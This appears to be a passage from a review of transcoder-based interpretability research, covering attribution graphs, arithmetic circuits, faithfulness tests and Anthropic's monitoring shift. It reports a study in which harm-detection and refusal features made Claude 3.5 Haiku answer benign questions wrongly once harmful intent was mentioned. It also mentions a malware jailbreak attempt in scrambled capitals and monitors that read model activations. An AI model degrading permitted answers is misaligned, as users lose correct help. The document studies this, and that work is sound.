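A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

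Unlike a feature in a single-layer transcoder, s may have written to the stream at several layers before t reads it. If both features are at the same token, the weight, ignoring attention, is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t's. Suppose s is in layer 3 and t in layer 6, and the decoder vectors of s for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with t's encoder vector. The weight is then 0.9, and if s has an activation of 2, the edge is 1.8. Paths through attention heads add more terms, as they did with single-layer transcoders. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the JumpReLU.

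Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, through paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then prune the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. Unlike the greedy search of Dunefsky and colleagues, the calculation can identify a node that influences the output through many weak paths. It ignores signs, though, so two paths that cancel both count as influential.

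A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes", which they acknowledge is subjective. Some graphs remain unreadable because their error nodes have no incoming edges and so cannot be explained. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

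### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test because a researcher can check a feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues made an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph contained four main kinds of feature.

| Kind of feature | What activates it | Examples for 36+59 |
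|---|---|---|
| Input | A property of the number just read | Ends in 6; is about 59 |
| Add function | A property of one of the two numbers, at the equals sign | Add a number ending in 9; add about 57 |
| Lookup table | A pair of properties, one for each number | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9; about 36 plus about 60 |
| Sum | A property of the answer | Ends in 5; is about 92; ends in 95 |

The model works on the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel. One path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to give a last digit of 5. Other paths, with varying precision, put the answer around 92. Together these activate the feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found a similar "bag of heuristics" by studying neurons, and the CLT adds the connections between the heuristics.

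The lookup table features recognize particular pairs of numbers. The model needs this intermediate step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the two numbers. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature activates on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also activate on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

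To test the graph, the researchers drove the activations of one supernode at a time to negative values in the original model, with attention held fixed. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The model then output 98 instead of 95, with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking numerology about such errors "with a grain of salt". Replacing the missing 6 with a second 9 would explain the final 8, since 9 + 9 = 18, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and the model output 91.

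The experiment is good evidence that the model handles the last digit and the approximate size separately. It is weaker evidence for the details of the graph. With attention fixed, suppressing one feature will almost certainly affect the features it connects to directly, so only the effects further along are a real test. The researchers also typically tried several layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect. Even here, they had trouble labelling features. From ordinary text examples alone, they had mislabelled a "6 plus 9" lookup feature as a feature for sums ending in 5.

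### Interference

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To describe a circuit that holds for every prompt, one would want to read it from the weights alone, but Dunefsky and colleagues had found the weights to be an unreliable guide to which connections mattered. Ameisen and colleagues identified interference as a major reason. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and almost every pair has some connection. Two features that never activate on the same text can have a large connection that has no effect on what the model does.

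In the 18-layer model, for instance, one feature promotes the names of games, but some of its strongest connections by weight were to features for peptides, oil refinement and text in base 64, a way of encoding data as characters. The researchers also sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in the sample. Some of these pairs might be active together on other text, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

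Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a statistic about how the two features behave on real text. For a connection V from feature i to feature j, with E for the average over a large dataset, the corrected weight is

V_TWERA = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average activation of feature i, counting tokens more when feature j is more active. If the two features never activate together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears, however large V is. If the fraction is 5, a V of 0.1 becomes 0.5. After this correction, the game feature's strongest connections included Sudoku, billiards, bingo and the word "play".

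The correction makes many tiny weights large, so the ranking depends heavily on the statistics and less on the weights. It also deletes important inhibitory connections, because if feature i reliably prevents feature j from activating, the two are never active together. Attribution graphs have a related gap. By default they show only active features, so they omit any that the model has suppressed.

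Interference is less of a problem in a narrow domain. When the researchers kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts, most of the connections made sense from the weights alone. The "6 plus 9" lookup feature, for example, fed features for sums of 15, 25, 35 and 95. But choosing those features also required running the model on text.

Interference limits the benefit for circuit analysis that Anthropic's researchers had promised in January 2024. Their algebra makes the edges of an attribution graph exact for the local replacement model, but finding the connections that matter requires activations from a particular prompt or a large dataset. Ameisen and colleagues say an ideal circuit would have parts and connections that are interpretable and valid on every input, and they acknowledge that their graphs are valid only locally.

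## Tests of the replacements and work on attention, 2025 and 2026

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original only if both reach their outputs by the same steps, which training does not guarantee. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and you can't tell from the list which one was used. A poor transcoder can misrepresent the computation, whereas a poor SAE only makes it hard to follow. Olah, who co-wrote the January 2024 note, admits he underappreciated at the time how radical the switch from SAEs to transcoders was.

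### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same change in their 18-layer model and in its local replacement, then comparing the effects in later layers. With attention patterns frozen in both, the two models agree exactly until something disturbs them. The researchers disturbed the residual stream at a single token by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random vector, or changing an earlier feature. For each model, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones at each later layer, then measured how well the two resulting vectors matched.

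One layer after the disturbance, the vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the mismatch grew with every later layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes came to differ enormously, perhaps because the local replacement holds fixed the rescaling that would normally limit a disturbance. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLPs better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their error was smaller after one layer, but in the largest ones it grew slightly faster.

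A less demanding test gave a better result. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how much each later feature changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. The test didn't distinguish positive from negative effects, and it gives little information about their exact sizes. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that their circuits may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

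### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

Olah's toy model shows how a mismatch can arise. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When the inputs were random, a transcoder trained on this network found the same neurons. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this one input and produced the whole output. Its ordinary features for the three positions shifted so that they did not activate on that input.

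The original network has no such shortcut and handles the repeated input like any other. The shortcut incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, though, because it needs one active feature where the faithful solution needs three. Olah found that the amount of memorization depended on the product of how often the input recurred and how strong the penalty was. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the memorization, because the output is correct. Memorization would be even harder to diagnose in a real language model, because the model may itself have memorized some repeated passages, and a feature for one of those would be faithful.

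The Jacobian does reveal the problem in the toy model. This is the matrix that records how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. In the original network every output depends on its own input alone. In the transcoder, at the repeated input, each of the three outputs appeared to depend on all three inputs. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

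which training can estimate cheaply by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. The memorizing feature disappeared, though some of the others remained slightly distorted.

Olah presented this as an unfinished solution. A transcoder can get around the sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. Their activations stay small, so they add little to the penalty, but they still change the Jacobian. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable if the model uses superposition. When a feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help to represent. A good transcoder would ignore the nine small components.

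*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a small model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known, that CLTs can turn a circuit of several successive steps into a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same outputs. Ordinary transcoders are partly protected from this error because each replaces a single step and has to match the model's true state after it. CLTs have less protection because their features can write directly to layers far ahead. Anthropic's researchers had warned of this problem when they introduced crosscoders, and had suspected an instance of it in their Copenhagen example. The Boolean result does not establish how often it happens in language models.

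### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

The January note left open whether predictive features were better or worse than those of SAEs, and the 2024 comparison by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda was too small to settle it. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI used about 500 features from each network and had a language model do the rating. They also proposed the skip transcoder:

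f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The added term, W_skip x, is a linear map from input to output. With only k features active, an ordinary transcoder can respond to small changes in its input along at most k directions, while an MLP responds along many more. The linear map supplies some of the missing directions.

For the rating, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The table gives Llama's accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, and the percentage by which the model's loss rose when the trained network replaced the MLP.

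| Model and active features | Accuracy: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
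| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Both kinds of transcoder had features that were easier to explain than the SAEs'. The skip transcoder damaged the model's predictions less than the SAE did, but the plain transcoder damaged them more in both comparisons. The plain transcoder unexpectedly did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests that training was uneven. The skip connection also makes circuit analysis harder, because part of the MLP's work goes through a matrix that no feature describes. Paulo and colleagues expected their design to help with circuits but did not test it on any.

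A feature can be easy to explain without being something the model uses. Checking for this requires a model whose true components are known, and Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built one in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026). Their five-layer model, trained on TinyStories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP but lets only eight activate on any token. Its neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, and looked for the learned vector closest to each neuron's true output vector.

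The transcoder's normalized error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. Its average cosine similarity to the true output vectors was 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. These averages correspond to angles of roughly 45 and 62 degrees, so even the transcoder's outputs were often well off.

The result is surprising because the SAE had the easier task. The MLP's output in this model is a sum of eight fixed vectors, and the SAE only had to separate them. But the transcoder had almost the same design as the MLP it was imitating, which may have helped it. Korznikov and colleagues answered this objection by changing the number of active features and the sparsity rule, and the transcoder still did better on every measure. Their test shows that transcoders are better than SAEs at finding the units of an MLP that is already sparse. It doesn't show whether transcoders find the right units in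 an ordinary MLP, where there may be superposition.

### Features that copy neurons

Also in October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The LessWrong experiment on imitating an MLP had also found neuron copies, but in a tiny model and with a weak sparsity penalty. Shabalin had been one of the three researchers who recommended transcoders over SAEs the year before.

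A neuron in these models can have a positive or a negative activation, so the researchers counted it as two units. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such features were rare in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, their share of the transcoder's features ranged from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. Because they activated far more often than other features, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations in those layers.

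Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the MLP. They ran several tests on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B:

- The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together gave about 0.05.
- They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, 9,800 features of one transcoder had a match in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, including 10,500 neuron features.
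- In one type of transcoder, the other features ended training fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Neuron features had moved away almost completely. In a second type, most of the features that still activated had moved, whether or not they matched neurons.

The second result is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. In the largest transcoder, more than half of the recurring features were not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not work out what these features are. But making the transcoder about 30 times wider increased the number of recurring features by only slightly more than a factor of two.

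They also built a replacement from the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token and passing the result through one learned linear map. It matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP's output vector less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons because the linear map was trained partly to match predictions, while a transcoder is usually trained only to match the MLP's output.

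Transcoder features did capture some things that individual neurons don't. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active, while the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red. The study is also limited in that it covers hardly any cross-layer transcoders, uses automated ratings throughout, and measures faithfulness only for very small changes to the input.

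The two October papers are compatible. The true components in Korznikov and colleagues' model were neurons, so a transcoder that copied neurons would have had a perfect score. If a transcoder copies neurons in an ordinary model, it is unclear why one needs the transcoder. The answer depends on how much superposition there is. If neurons mix many concepts, some of the MLP's Jacobian is a by-product of that mixing, as Olah argued, and a useful feature need not match the Jacobian closely. If most neurons are already meaningful, the features that match no neuron look more like artefacts of training.

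Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have recently argued for the second view. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, again counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These figures depend on the threshold for weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. Korznikov and colleagues showed that mixing does occur when a network is forced to compress. When they trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse one, each of the ordinary MLP's neurons drew mainly on about 150 of the original neurons. Because they imposed this compression, the result does not show how much a normally trained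 model compresses.

### Sparse transforms and sparse models

Anthropic responded to some of these weaknesses by changing what the replacement is made of. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), argue that transcoders shatter a computation into too many small pieces, such as the separate lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Their alternative, called a MOLT, has units that apply a whole matrix to the input:

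f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The first factor determines whether unit t is active, as in a transcoder. The product UₜVₜ is a matrix of limited rank, so an active unit can change the vector in many directions, whereas a transcoder feature can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error at the same sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also much closer to the MLP's. Transcoders became less faithful as they grew, while MOLTs were more stable.

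MOLTs lack the property that made transcoders attractive, because a unit has no fixed output vector that one can multiply by a later feature's encoder vector to get a connection. Lindsey and colleagues instead used SAE features as the nodes of the graph and labelled the edges with the transforms that carried them. Some transforms had a recognizable function, but others activated on words like "is" for no clear reason, or duplicated the features they carried.

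Another response is to train the language model itself to be sparse, so that no learned replacement is needed. OpenAI researchers did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) by forcing most of the model's weights to zero, which produced compact circuits that people could inspect. Korznikov and colleagues' model makes the activations sparse instead. They estimate that the number of active neurons can fall from 64 to eight without increasing the loss if the MLP is about 2.3 times wider, though they measured this only on small models trained on children's stories. Both methods avoid the question of whether a replacement is faithful, but they help explain only specially trained models, not existing ones.

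### Attention

The replacements discussed so far are all for MLPs, and attribution graphs still take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, in which an attention head found the word that had followed the previous "Aunt". When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from a list of possible end dates for the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B, but didn't show how the model identified B as correct, which depended on where it attended.

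Some researchers have followed the January note in trying to replace the attention block. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey (2024) developed gated attention blocks, and He and colleagues (2025) developed low-rank sparse attention. Both are sparse substitutes trained to reproduce what the original block does.

In its 2025 work, Anthropic kept the model's own attention heads and tried to explain their patterns. A head computes how much one token should attend to another by taking the dot product of a query vector from the first token and a key vector from the second. If each vector is a sum of feature contributions, the dot product is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, and a researcher can see which pairs raised the attention and which lowered it. But with 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs to examine for a single head and a single pair of tokens, and the behaviour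 may be spread over several heads. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that sparse replacements for attention layers would make such explanations more manageable, so the two approaches may eventually be combined.

An example of the second approach appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025. Purvi Goel, Wes Gurnee, Rowan Wang and Joshua Batson tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that "harm detection" features on the key side combined with a "refusal" feature on the query side to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence about why the heads attended less to the correct answer, and an attribution graph with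 fixed attention patterns could not have provided it.

### Transcoders in use in 2026

Researchers still use transcoders despite these doubts, usually to form hypotheses that they then test on the original model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used single-layer transcoders for five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to study whether language models plan ahead. Under their strict definition, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

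One of their tests used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to predict "an" rather than "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably predicted "an", and the two smallest always predicted "a". In the larger models' graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed features that promote "an".

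Hanna and Ameisen then changed these features in the models. Setting them to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had got it wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. When they froze all the other features, the effects were much weaker, which suggests that the noun features work partly through intermediate ones, as the graphs had indicated. These interventions are stronger evidence than the graphs because they do not depend on the transcoder copying the MLP's mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen also used the same methods on rhyming couplets and found that the models often picked a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it.

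Studies like this explain particular behaviours, and some of the largest interpretability teams no longer treat a complete account of a model as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to AI safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

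Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models have acted badly, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking". Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
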